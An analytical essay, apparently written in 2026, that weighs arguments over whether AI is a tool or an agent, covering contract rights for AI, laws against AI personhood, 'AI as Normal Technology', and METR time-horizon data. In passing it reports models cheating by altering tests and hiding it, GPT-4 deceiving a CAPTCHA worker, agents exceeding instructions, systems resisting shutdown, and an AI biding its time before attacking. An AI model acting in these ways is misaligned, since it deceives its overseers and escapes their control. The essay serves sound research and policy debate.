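After 1,667 exchanges, trade has earned each side more than the 5,000 from a successful attack. Trade also gives the AI something to lose, so courts could fine it for breaking the law. This partly answers the objection that a machine would be indifferent to punishment, because even an AI that did not mind prison would mind losing the computing power it needs for its goals.

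### How much the game proves

Contract rights turn the prisoner's dilemma into a game in which peace and war are both stable, and the outcome depends on trust. Salib and Goldstein call cooperation the dominant strategy in this game, which is too strong. A side that expects the other to attack still does better by attacking, because it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. If a lifetime of trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side does better by trading only if it is more than 50% sure that the other will trade. If trade is worth 10,000, that threshold falls to about 17%. Salib and Goldstein do argue that the law would help by giving both sides a shared expectation of how the other will act.

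They also ignore the preference for earlier rewards, and say that including it would generally just mean more exchanges before cooperation was worth more than an attack. But if each exchange is worth 0.1% less than the one before it, the infinite series adds up to only 3,000, and trade never catches up with an attack. At a discount of 5% a year, trade would have to bring each side about 250 a year, or some 83 exchanges, to match the 5,000. Real exchanges could be frequent and large enough to make that easy, but this is an assumption about the economy and doesn't follow from the logic of contracts.

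A more serious problem is that an attack is always worth 5,000, however long the two sides have been trading. Trade is supposed to make both of them richer, so there should be more to seize each year. An AI might reasonably trade until it was strong enough to win and then attack. Salib and Goldstein consider the worry that AI systems would use contract rights to gain power, and still expect the rights to be beneficial overall, but the simple model doesn't establish this.

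Trade also requires people to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely here on comparative advantage. If an AI can earn €1,000 an hour designing drugs and could inspect a warehouse in an hour, it gains by paying a person €100 to do the inspection, even if the person takes all day. This works only while the AI's time is scarce, because an AI that can run another copy of itself for €50 will use the copy instead.

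They support the model with evidence about people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other have less religious violence today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. This is decent evidence that commerce makes conflict between people less likely, although Britain and Germany were major trading partners in 1914. It is much weaker evidence about software that can copy itself and might one day need nothing from its trading partners.

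### The argument that rights mean losing control

Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre, the president of the Future of Life Institute, also expect AI systems to act in ways their owners do not want, but in *The Rights Monster* (2026) they reach the opposite conclusion about rights. They separate natural personhood, which human beings have because of what they are, from juristic personhood, which companies have because it is convenient. The distinction dates back at least to about 1250, when Pope Innocent IV wrote in a commentary that a monastery could hold rights, but that these differed in kind from the rights of beings with souls.

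Hoel and Aguirre argue that natural personhood requires a unified consciousness that lasts over time and can feel good and bad things. They think that today's neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, given how they are built. They add that even a conscious system, if it runs as a swarm of copies, lacks the single lasting subject that a person needs. The premise that persons must be conscious is controversial. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that a political account of personhood taken from the philosopher John Rawls does not require sentience, so a system that feels nothing could in principle be a person.

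Hoel and Aguirre oppose juristic personhood because of its consequences. Hoel's *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* (2026) argues that rights exist to give their holders freedom from control, so giving AI systems rights means losing control of them. AI systems can copy themselves, so if they could vote, they would soon outnumber human voters. Salib and Goldstein don't propose votes for AI, and they consider political rights superfluous. But Hoel and Aguirre expect systems with a few rights to use them to obtain more. They point to proposals in Delaware for a company run entirely by an AI agent. Such an agent would in practice have all the rights that companies have accumulated over centuries, including the right to spend money on American elections.

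The history of companies is evidence for this slippery slope. Judges and legislators extended companies' rights well beyond owning property and making contracts, largely because the people who ran the companies wanted more. AI systems with money could also hire lawyers to seek more rights. The claim that rights in themselves mean a loss of control is less convincing. Companies have many rights, and governments still fine them, regulate them and dissolve them. But governments can also imprison a company's directors, and a company run by an AI might not have any.

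Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, dispute the claim about control even for natural personhood. They argue that American courts balance fundamental rights against other people's safety, and would generally allow a safety authority to suspend a dangerous AI person as long as its weights and state were saved. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. This is a good reply to the objection that rights would outlaw an off-switch, but it doesn't show that the switch would work on a system trying to avoid it.

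The reply also raises a problem for Salib and Goldstein, who count shutting a system down as an attack. An AI that expected people to suspend it whenever its goals differed from theirs would have little reason to trust them, even if they kept a backup. The two proposals are compatible only if the AI can avoid suspension by obeying the law, as most people can avoid prison.

Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about timing. Salib and Goldstein describe today's systems as too weak to compete with humanity, so their game is no reason to give them rights now. They also say a ban on building dangerous systems might be wise if feasible. Hoel and Aguirre want to keep control for as long as people have it. They recommend human control over every AI system, a register of systems, and a type of network with as little capacity for consciousness as possible. The last is a claim about design,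 much like Bryson's advice not to build machines to which people would owe duties.

For now, Hoel and Aguirre seem to have the better case. Personhood would create the liability shield problem immediately, while the benefits in the game depend on payoffs that nobody can measure. But if companies build systems that can resist shutdown, refusing to grant them rights would not restore control, and something like Salib and Goldstein's bargain might be worth trying.

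### American laws against AI personhood

Several American states have already legislated on AI personhood. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists laws in Idaho, North Dakota and Utah, and counts at least nine state legislatures that have passed or considered such measures. JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) confirms that Tennessee's bill passed both houses in April 2026, and AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that the governor signed it. That would make four states, which fits Hoel and Aguirre's count of "at least four" in November.

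| State | Where the measure stands | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 | Denies personhood to AI |
| North Dakota | Law since 2023 | Leaves AI out of the legal definition of a person |
| Utah | Law since 2024 | Bars government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person |
| Tennessee | Reportedly signed in April 2026 | Leaves AI out of the definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person" |
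| Oklahoma | Passed the House 94–2; still a bill in April 2026 | Would deny AI personhood |
| Ohio | In a House committee in April 2026 | Would deny AI personhood and declare AI nonsentient |

In June 2026 The Regulatory Review also listed pending bills in South Carolina, Washington and Missouri.

The laws in Idaho and Utah set AI's legal status. Idaho's denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment in a single sentence, and Utah's list also includes the weather. Animals have goals of their own, so these laws don't depend on AI lacking goals. They adopt part of the normative claim without settling the descriptive claim.

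Lawmakers sometimes justify their laws less carefully than they write them. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* quotes Cody Maynard, the sponsor of the Oklahoma bill, who called AI "a man-made tool" that "should not have any more rights than a hammer would". He moves from what AI is to what rights it should have, which requires the premise that man-made tools should have no rights, but companies are also man-made and have many rights. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* finds a similar problem in Idaho and Utah, where legislators explained personhood in terms of genetics, although both states recognise corporations as persons.

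Ohio's House Bill 469 would prevent AI systems from marrying, owning property, leading a business or bearing liability, and would make users liable for them, according to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025). These rules concern status and responsibility. But the text quoted in *Ohio House Bill 469* also declares AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes" under Ohio law and forbids anyone to consider them conscious or self-aware. Passing a law cannot change whether a system can feel anything, which is a question of fact.

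A generous reading is that the bill only sets a legal classification for AI, much as the US Supreme Court ruled in 1893 that tomatoes were vegetables for the purpose of import duties, although botanists call them fruit. But Ohio's declaration would apply for all legal purposes. If researchers found strong evidence that some AI system could suffer, an Ohio court would apparently have to ignore it, even in a case that had nothing to do with personhood.

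The bill could set a rule about legal status without declaring that AI systems are nonsentient. Its sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, argues that the law must draw a clear line between people and programs because AI systems are beginning to act more like humans, Fox News reports. That reason would apply whether or not the systems were sentient. The declaration also wouldn't show that AI behaves as a tool, because Salib and Goldstein's game works the same way for machines that feel nothing.

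*Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* criticises all these measures as premature and too categorical, and says each permanently closes the question of AI personhood. The criticism is fair to Ohio's declaration but too harsh on Idaho's law, which makes no claim about consciousness. A later legislature could also repeal Idaho's law by an ordinary vote.

In practice, a ban on AI personhood may also fail to cover a company run by an AI. If Delaware allowed such companies, the legal person would be the company, and other states normally recognise companies formed in Delaware. Tennessee's exclusion of AI from the term "natural person" would make no difference, because no company is a natural person. Ohio's bill would bar AI systems from leading a business, but it is unclear whether Ohio could enforce that rule against a company formed elsewhere.

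## The essay "AI as Normal Technology" and its critics

Salib and Goldstein proposed a bargain with AI systems in case people can no longer control them, but Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people can keep control by fairly ordinary means. In "AI as Normal Technology", which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They present their thesis as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it, but readers still have to work out which parts support the others.

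Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "tool that we can and should remain in control of", which combines a factual claim ("can") with a normative one ("should"). They use "tool" to mean something that people can keep under control, even if it acts by itself. This sense differs from both Bryson's and Karnofsky's.

That allows for goals that nobody chose. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by circling the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. So they are not making the descriptive claim that AI pursues no goals of its own, although some readers probably think they are. In a note, they add that their thesis is separate from whether a user should think of a particular system as a tool or as something like a co-worker.

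### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI methods have improved rapidly. They argue that new methods affect the economy only after companies turn them into products and people change how they work, and that these later steps are slow. They and their colleagues had examined about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether they will commit crimes, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

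Safety is a major reason AI spreads slowly in fields such as medicine. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it partly relied on doctors having already spotted the sepsis. Chatbots spread faster, but people did not use them much. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

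This is good evidence that AI had changed work only a little by early 2025. But we can infer almost nothing from it about how AI systems behave, because a system with its own goals could spread just as slowly.

### Control as a growing share of work

"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI's largest effects will take decades, however fast the methods improve. Electricity did little for productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines. By playing against itself, the program AlphaZero learned within hours to play chess better than any human. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but this took over two decades because a mistake on a real road can kill someone.

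Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to become a growing share of human work, much as factory workers went from making things by hand to monitoring machines. They favor audits, automatic cut-offs, monitors that alert a person when something looks wrong, and strict limits on what a system can access. For example, a grocery could let its ordering program make purchases of up to €1,000 on its own, require a manager to approve larger ones, and give it no access to the payroll. They do not want a person to approve every action, because that person would end up approving actions without checking them, or the company would lose out to a less careful rival.

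Whether such measures are enough depends on how capable AI becomes. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect AI to be meaningfully more capable than people who use AI. They predict, for instance, that AI will not do much better than trained human teams at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests.

"AI as Normal Technology" also predicts that market forces will encourage companies to control AI, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. As evidence, it cites four self-driving car companies. Waymo had the best safety record and did best commercially, while Uber sold its self-driving unit and Cruise was closing. The essay concedes that competition did not make social media safer, partly because it is hard to trace social harms to a particular product. The market for AI agents could resemble either industry.

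"AI as Normal Technology" describes catastrophic misalignment, in which advanced AI does enormous harm by acting against its developer's or user's intentions, as the most speculative risk it discusses. It uses "speculative" to mean that further research might show the true risk to be zero. For example, astronomers once gave the asteroid YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until better measurements settled whether it would. The paper argues that nuclear war is different because measurement cannot show whether it will happen.

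Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic mainly because companies test systems on minor jobs before trusting them with important ones. If a robot stole paperclips because someone told it to fetch them as quickly as possible, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. This is a good reply to worries about machines that take instructions too literally, but it is less convincing for a system that behaves well only during tests. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception an engineering problem and point out that developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI to catch it. They may be right, but nobody had shown this for highly capable systems.

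### Which parts depend on which

| Claim | Part of the thesis | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| AI is changing work slowly | Description | Data on how people use AI |
| AI's largest effects will take decades | Prediction | Past technologies being a good guide to AI |
| People can keep control without drastic new policies | Prediction | AI not becoming much more capable than people who use AI |
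| People should keep control | Prescription | Values, with no forecast needed |
| Governments should not try to confine powerful AI to a few developers | Prescription | Largely the forecast about control, plus doubts about enforcement |

The claim that people should stay in control would be at least as reasonable if AI were about to become extremely dangerous, but the essay's policies depend more on its forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which means preparing society to absorb shocks, over attempts to limit who can build powerful AI. Most of their proposals, such as protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to report incidents, would help whether or not AI becomes extremely dangerous. But they admit that promoting competition and open models, which anyone can download, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

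The prediction also depends on the prescription. Narayanan and Kapoor write that societies "probably will not (and should not)" allow AI developers to scale up experiments on people rapidly. If societies ignored this advice, progress might be faster than they predict. Inferring what people will do from what they ought to do requires another premise, and theirs is that the risks of giving up control will deter companies from going too far. This deterrent looks weaker than they hoped, given how eagerly companies have sold AI agents since the essay was published.

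### The AI Futures Project's objections

Also in April 2025, the AI Futures Project published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become far more capable than people within a few years. The group's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, makes six objections.

One objection is mainly to the essay's description of AI. The group argues that the most aggressive users determine how fast AI spreads, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious institutions. Hospitals may take years to buy a sepsis predictor, but in one study 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without involving the hospital. The most important users in the group's scenario are the AI companies, which are skilled, lightly regulated and keen to automate their own research.

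The group disputes the prediction. It attributes the slow progress of self-driving cars to how inefficiently today's AI learns from data, noting that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It also sees no reason why the limits of ability should lie at the human level. Someone in 1980 might have thought that professional pundits were as good as forecasters could get, but researchers later found ordinary people who forecast better, and then found ways of combining their forecasts that were more accurate still.

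The group also doubts that people can control AI unless it is aligned, meaning that it reliably does what people want. Similarly, an intelligence agency needs good computer security, but it also has to make sure its employees aren't enemy spies. But the group concedes that control might work indefinitely if AI remained "minimally-intelligent and unagentic". The dispute about control is therefore largely about what AI will be like.

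The group's remaining objections are to the essay's prescription. The group thinks the category of speculative risk makes no sense, because forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. The group adds that even if the category made sense, governments should not neglect such risks the way many people neglected Covid in early 2020 because a pandemic still seemed uncertain. It also objects to leaving preparations until the danger is closer, which it compares to putting off action on antibiotic resistance.

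The objection about speculative risk is good and also applies to other parts of the essay. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to worry about AI eroding social trust, but that risk is uncertain too. The complaint about waiting is less fair, since they recommend early warning systems and more research on risks now. The group itself calls Narayanan and Kapoor about 75% allies.

### The 2025 guide

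In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor tried to correct several misreadings of their essay in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They explained that "normal" does not mean trivial or predictable, and pointed out that the popularity of AI companions surprised most observers. They also denied that OpenAI's disappointing GPT-5 supported their view. They expect AI's effects to be slow even if its abilities keep growing quickly, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough is evidence for or against their position.

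They did not answer the AI Futures Project point by point, because they thought the two sides were mostly addressing different questions. On adoption, they replied that people can have access to AI without changing how they work. Almost a year after ChatGPT's first "thinking" model came out, less than 1% of ChatGPT's users were using such models on any given day. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but this included transcribing notes, and only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. The 12% figure is hard to reconcile with the 76% in the other study, and the two surveys probably measured different things.

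Narayanan and Kapoor also explained why they had said so little about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems. They thought the field was nowhere close to it. Even if it happened, they did not expect it to produce superintelligence, because better technical design cannot remove obstacles outside the system, such as regulation and the need for real-world experience. But they acknowledged in a note that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if researchers achieved recursive self-improvement.

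The guide reduces the thesis to the claim that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when companies develop it, so people have many opportunities to influence the result. Narayanan and Kapoor call this a very weak claim that many readers will find almost tautological. They also say that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". That is a strong claim, and it depends on the separate forecast about how capable AI will become, not just on the weak one. The line between development and deployment is also unclear when a company uses its own models for its research, the case the AI Futures Project cares about most.

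### The joint statement

In July 2025, people from both sides spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future, but found none. In November they published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk, based on a first draft by the researcher Nicholas Carlini.

They still disagreed about the long run. The three "AI 2027" authors who took part gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything at least as well as the best humans, but faster and cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor expected humans to outperform AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

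They disagreed about when strong AGI would arrive, so they made their shared forecasts conditional. All of them accepted that AI would be a normal technology before strong AGI, and that strong AGI, if it arrived within the next decade, would not be normal at all. People can accept both statements whatever date they expect.

The statement deals with policy separately, and most of its recommendations make sense on either forecast. For example, both sides agreed that current AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems such as data centres or nuclear weapons. Someone who expects AI to remain unreliable has good reason to support this, and so does someone who expects it to develop dangerous goals. They can agree on the normative claim without agreeing on the facts or the bridging premise.

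This method doesn't work for policies that depend on the disputed forecast. Everyone agreed that alignment is unsolved and shouldn't be the only defence. But the "AI 2027" team thought solving it would be essential for strong AGI, because they expected other controls to fail. In a note of their own, they added that it might one day make sense to hand important decisions to AI systems that had proved trustworthy.

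The statement predicts that before strong AGI, AI "will mostly function as a tool" and won't be able to work autonomously for long periods. It also advises people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. This advice makes sense if "tool" means something that can't do much without people, but it would be odd if the word meant something without goals of its own, since people don't worry about misalignment in things like hammers. The forecast is therefore about what AI can do alone, and researchers can test it.

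### How much work AI can finish alone

The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. The result is a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long people take to complete tasks that the model solves with 50% probability (Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). The horizon is measured in human working time, so a model that does a person's eight-hour job in twenty minutes gets credit for eight hours.

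METR's standard method assumes that a model's chance of success falls along a smooth curve as tasks get longer:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's horizon, and *b* sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *t* equals *h*, the success rate is 50%. If a model had a horizon of 40 hours, or a working week, and *b* were 0.6, it would succeed at about 90% of one-hour tasks and 72% of tasks that take a person an eight-hour working day.

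METR (2026) found that the longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote that Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon in January 2026, at about five hours. She expected the record to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of passing 40 hours. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours.

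METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

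The exact figures are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In the January test set, only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, and METR estimated the rest. METR (2026) reported that, as of March, none of its roughly 230 tasks was longer than 30 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a plausible systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the doubling time barely changed. Even if we divide a 40-hour week by 2.3, a model can still do about 17 hours of human work, or two working days, without help.

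Models do much worse when success depends on judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The joint statement didn't say how long a "long period" is, but most employers would say that someone who completes a week's work without help is working autonomously for a long period. Models still fail at judgement, so strong AGI has not arrived and the forecast ought to hold now. For software it looks wrong, at least about what models can do on a good attempt, but it may still be right about how far people can rely on them and about other kinds of work.

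The "AI 2027" team had partly hedged with a note that AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI, but Narayanan and Kapoor added no such reservation.

Like the sales of AI agents, these results don't show that the models have goals of their own. But a longer task requires more sub-goals, and the person who set the task chooses fewer of them.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The joint statement also predicted that automating parts of AI research would speed up progress, "but not dramatically so", because the parts still done by people would limit the overall pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct test so far. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and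 most of the increase was probably due to AI. The plausible range was about 1.3 to 3 times.

Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as roughly a doubling, though whether a doubling counts as dramatic is partly a matter of words. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that the company has already crossed this threshold, while Anthropic told investors only that it "may imminently" do so. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of it was open to several interpretations. The evidence still counts against the shared forecast, and it concerns the one development that Narayanan and Kapoor said would make their thesis more likely to be wrong.

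### Narayanan and Kapoor in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept the framework but now put more emphasis on its condition. In his July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework was correct and useful "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement made the future very different from the past. He took that possibility seriously but was not very worried about it, and he did not think any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

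In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation called STABL in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They still expect human and organisational change to limit the pace, and they treat alignment as only one part of a broad set of defences. But they now list the prospects of recursive self-improvement among the things society needs evidence about, which is more cautious than saying the field is nowhere close to it.

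They have also worked on measuring what time horizons leave out. A paper they wrote with others, which the Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes, proposes that developers measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has improved more slowly. This is sensible, since an employer couldn't trust an agent with a week's work if it succeeded only half the time. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor was not surprised that models did badly on METR's open-ended tasks.

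The new evidence affects the three parts of Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis differently. Descriptions of AI as unable to do long jobs alone are out of date, at least for software. Millions of people now use programming agents, but that doesn't settle whether AI is still spreading slowly, which also depends on how much people use AI and for what, as Narayanan and Kapoor rightly point out.

The essay's prediction is harder to defend. A doubling of research speed inside one company weakens the essay's forecast that AI will not become much more capable than people who use AI, and its argument that people can stay in control depends heavily on that forecast. OpenAI's agents have also exceeded their instructions in 2026. The doubling does not refute the essay's forecast about decades of economic change, and the old obstacles to adoption still exist outside the company.

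The core prescription, that people should remain in control, does not depend on these forecasts. The claim that keeping them in control requires no drastic policies is less well supported. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor advised governments to promote open models cautiously and to be ready to change course if AI's trajectory changed. A government following this advice would now have good reason to find out what the redacted evidence shows before promoting open models further.

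## Yuval Noah Harari's claim that AI is an agent, and the replies to it

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a tool even if it acts by itself, as long as people can control it. The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari, who wrote *Sapiens* and *Nexus*, said on the American television programme *The Daily Show* that AI is not a tool because it acts by itself. Anoush Margaryan, a professor at Copenhagen Business School and visiting fellow at the Oxford Internet Institute, replied in August 2025. *AI is not an agent* calls Harari's view "erroneous but increasingly dominant" and insists that AI is a tool. Harari and Margaryan mean very different things by "agent", so they may not contradict each other as directly as they seem to.

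### Harari's three sentences

In the passage Margaryan quotes, Harari says that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent". His reason is that no earlier technology could "make decisions and invent new ideas by itself". He warns that people have created something that "can potentially take power away from us".

In September 2023, Harari told a London audience that AI was "the first tool in history that can make decisions by itself" (Fortune, 2023). He contrasted it with the atom bomb, because a human being decided to bomb Hiroshima. He later called AI an "agent" instead of a "tool", but his claim about its behaviour stayed the same. By "agent" he seems to mean anything that makes decisions and has ideas by itself.

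Taken literally, the second sentence is false, since a thermostat decides when to turn on the heating, but Harari presumably means decisions that nobody settled in advance. According to The Christian Post, he said at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that AI can "learn and change by itself", and compared it to a knife that decides whether to "cut salad or to commit murder".

Harari's knife might decide how to cut the salad its owner asked for, or it might decide to commit murder instead. The vending-machine tests are evidence only of the first kind of decision, since people had set the target. Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* reports that Harari also spoke of survival instincts that AI develops through learning. This is a much stronger claim than that AI makes decisions, because such an instinct would be a goal that nobody chose.

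Harari illustrates the point about ideas in *Artificial Intelligence*, a guest post for the bookseller Barnes & Noble. Gutenberg's printing press could copy the Bible, but it couldn't write a commentary on it or compose a new holy book, and AI can do both. This is a real difference, but having ideas doesn't make something goal-directed. For example, the adviser Karnofsky imagined in 2012 would have invented cures for diseases and then just displayed them.

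The second sentence alone does not support the warning about power. AI systems would also have to be very capable and either take power or receive it from people. According to Boston Global Forum's *Yuval Noah Harari at WEF Davos 2026* (2026), Harari thinks that systems better than humans at producing stories and arguments could reshape law, religion, politics and finance, which all depend on language. That could happen even if the systems had no goals, as long as enough people followed their advice.

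None of this settles how the law should treat AI. Harari raised the question of legal personhood for AI at Davos, and Boston Global Forum reports that he called it a high-stakes choice because it could shift accountability away from people. Some of his readers are quicker to draw legal conclusions from the claim that AI is an agent. The business writer Bernard Marr, for example, argues in *When AI Becomes The New Immigrant* that most rules about technology assume that "humans decide, tools execute", so the usual models of accountability "start to wobble" once AI makes decisions. But the law already makes owners pay for harm their dogs cause, even though the owners didn't decide to cause it.

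### What Margaryan means by an agent

Margaryan's definition is much more demanding. It requires an agent's actions to show forethought, intentionality, self-reactiveness and self-reflexivity. She doesn't explain the terms, but they closely match the psychologist Albert Bandura's account of human agency. Roughly, Bandura meant that people anticipate the results of their actions, form plans and commit to them, keep themselves on course, and examine their own thoughts and motives.

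Her reasons for calling AI a tool are of several kinds.

| Margaryan's reason | What it concerns | Could new evidence about AI systems change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Machines currently lack the four features. | Behaviour, at least in part | Yes |
| An agent must have the four features. | What agency requires | No, it is a definition |
| Real collaborators need a similar capacity for intentional action or moral responsibility. | What agency requires | No, though AI might come to qualify |
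| Agency that people attribute to machines really belongs to those who design and control them. | Responsibility and power | Yes, if designers turned out to have little control |
| AI should remain under human control. | What people ought to do | Not by itself |

Only the first reason directly concerns how AI behaves, and Margaryan offers no evidence for it. It also looks weaker now than in 2025. Recent models can finish software tasks that take a person about a week, which is hard to do without anticipating later steps. Programming agents run their code, read the error messages and try again, which looks like self-reactiveness. Self-reflexivity is harder to judge, because a model can write a paragraph questioning its aims without changing what it does. Margaryan could reply that all four features require conscious experience, so nothing an AI does would count as evidence of them. Her first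 reason would then no longer be about behaviour.

When she explains the tool view, she mostly describes what people should do. She writes that AI "should remain firmly under human control", and cites the philosophers Josiah Ober and John Tasioulas, who argue that developers should build AI systems as intelligent tools and not as proxies for human agency. Their argument is about how AI should be designed, and it doesn't show that today's systems are already such tools.

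### If each adopted the other's definition

If Harari adopted Margaryan's definition, he could concede that AI is not yet an agent without changing his other two sentences or giving up his argument.

If Margaryan adopted Harari's definition of an agent, she would have to accept that AI systems make decisions and have ideas, or deny that they do so *by themselves*. The philosopher David Holtgrave offers a way to deny this in *An Agent or a Tool?*, where he imagines a painter who buys a robot that paints to order. At first the pictures often come out wrong, but with practice the painter learns what to ask for and what to expect. Bystanders still think the robot made the painting, while the painter sees the robot as a more elaborate brush. Holtgrave concludes that in such cases people see a second agent only because they don't know how to use the tool.

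Holtgrave considers the objection that AI systems are too opaque for anyone to gain this kind of knowledge. He replies that photographers master cameras without knowing the physics. He also argues that chance does not create a second agent, since people can throw dice on purpose.

This works well for an artist who looks at every picture and discards the bad ones, but less well for a system that carries out a long task before anyone sees the result. People also describe machines as having goals when they know how the machines work. Even a programmer who knows every line of a chess computer's code finds it easiest to predict that the computer will take an undefended queen by assuming that it is trying to win.

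Even if Harari and Margaryan agreed on definitions, they would still disagree about how far an AI system's decisions are those of its designers and users, and about whether people could lose control. Margaryan says little about losing control. She associates fears of superintelligence with longtermism and transhumanism, which she calls ideologies with strong backing from the technology sector. But an idea isn't false because of who backs it, and Margaryan herself worries that dependence on AI could reduce people's autonomy, which is close to Harari's warning about power.

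They don't seem to disagree about who *should* be in charge. Harari's third sentence is a warning only if it would be bad for people to lose power to AI.

### The screwdriver that leaves its toolbox

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer a similar question in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their argument is only about behaviour, and they give three main reasons: developers grow AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece, the systems already take initiative, and companies are trying to make them more agentic because customers want that.

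Their example of models that make up answers after being told to say "I don't know" is weak evidence of agency, because a faulty tool can also do things its owner doesn't want. Their example of cheating is stronger. Anthropic reported that its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet occasionally passed programming tests by returning the expected values or altering the tests themselves, which makes sense if we assume that the model was steering towards a pass. Users also said that it hid the cheating, although their reports are weaker evidence than Anthropic's.

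In another example, GPT-4 needed a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out of websites. When the worker asked if it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. Yudkowsky and Soares comment that once a screwdriver can plan its way out of its toolbox, it may be time to stop calling it "just a tool".

That is a good reply to the descriptive claim, at least if sub-goals count. But it doesn't refute the core of the normative claim. If a screwdriver escapes, it doesn't follow that it should have rights or that its owner shouldn't pay for the damage, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't argue that it does.

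Their argument is a bigger problem for the design claim. They write that engineers cannot produce docile tools "just because they wish it so". If nobody knows how to build capable AI that behaves as a tool, Margaryan's advice to build AI that way amounts to advice not to build very capable AI, which is much closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares want.

### "A tool, not a creature"

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023 that it was important to "think about GPT-4 as a tool, not a creature", and that people have "a great deal of control" over how they use it (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). GeekWire reported the same wording.

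Altman was answering a question about jobs. Senator Richard Blumenthal had quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. After Altman replied about jobs, another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had not revealed his worst fear, which Marcus doubted was about employment. Altman then said that if the technology went wrong, it could "go quite wrong", but he did not mention extinction.

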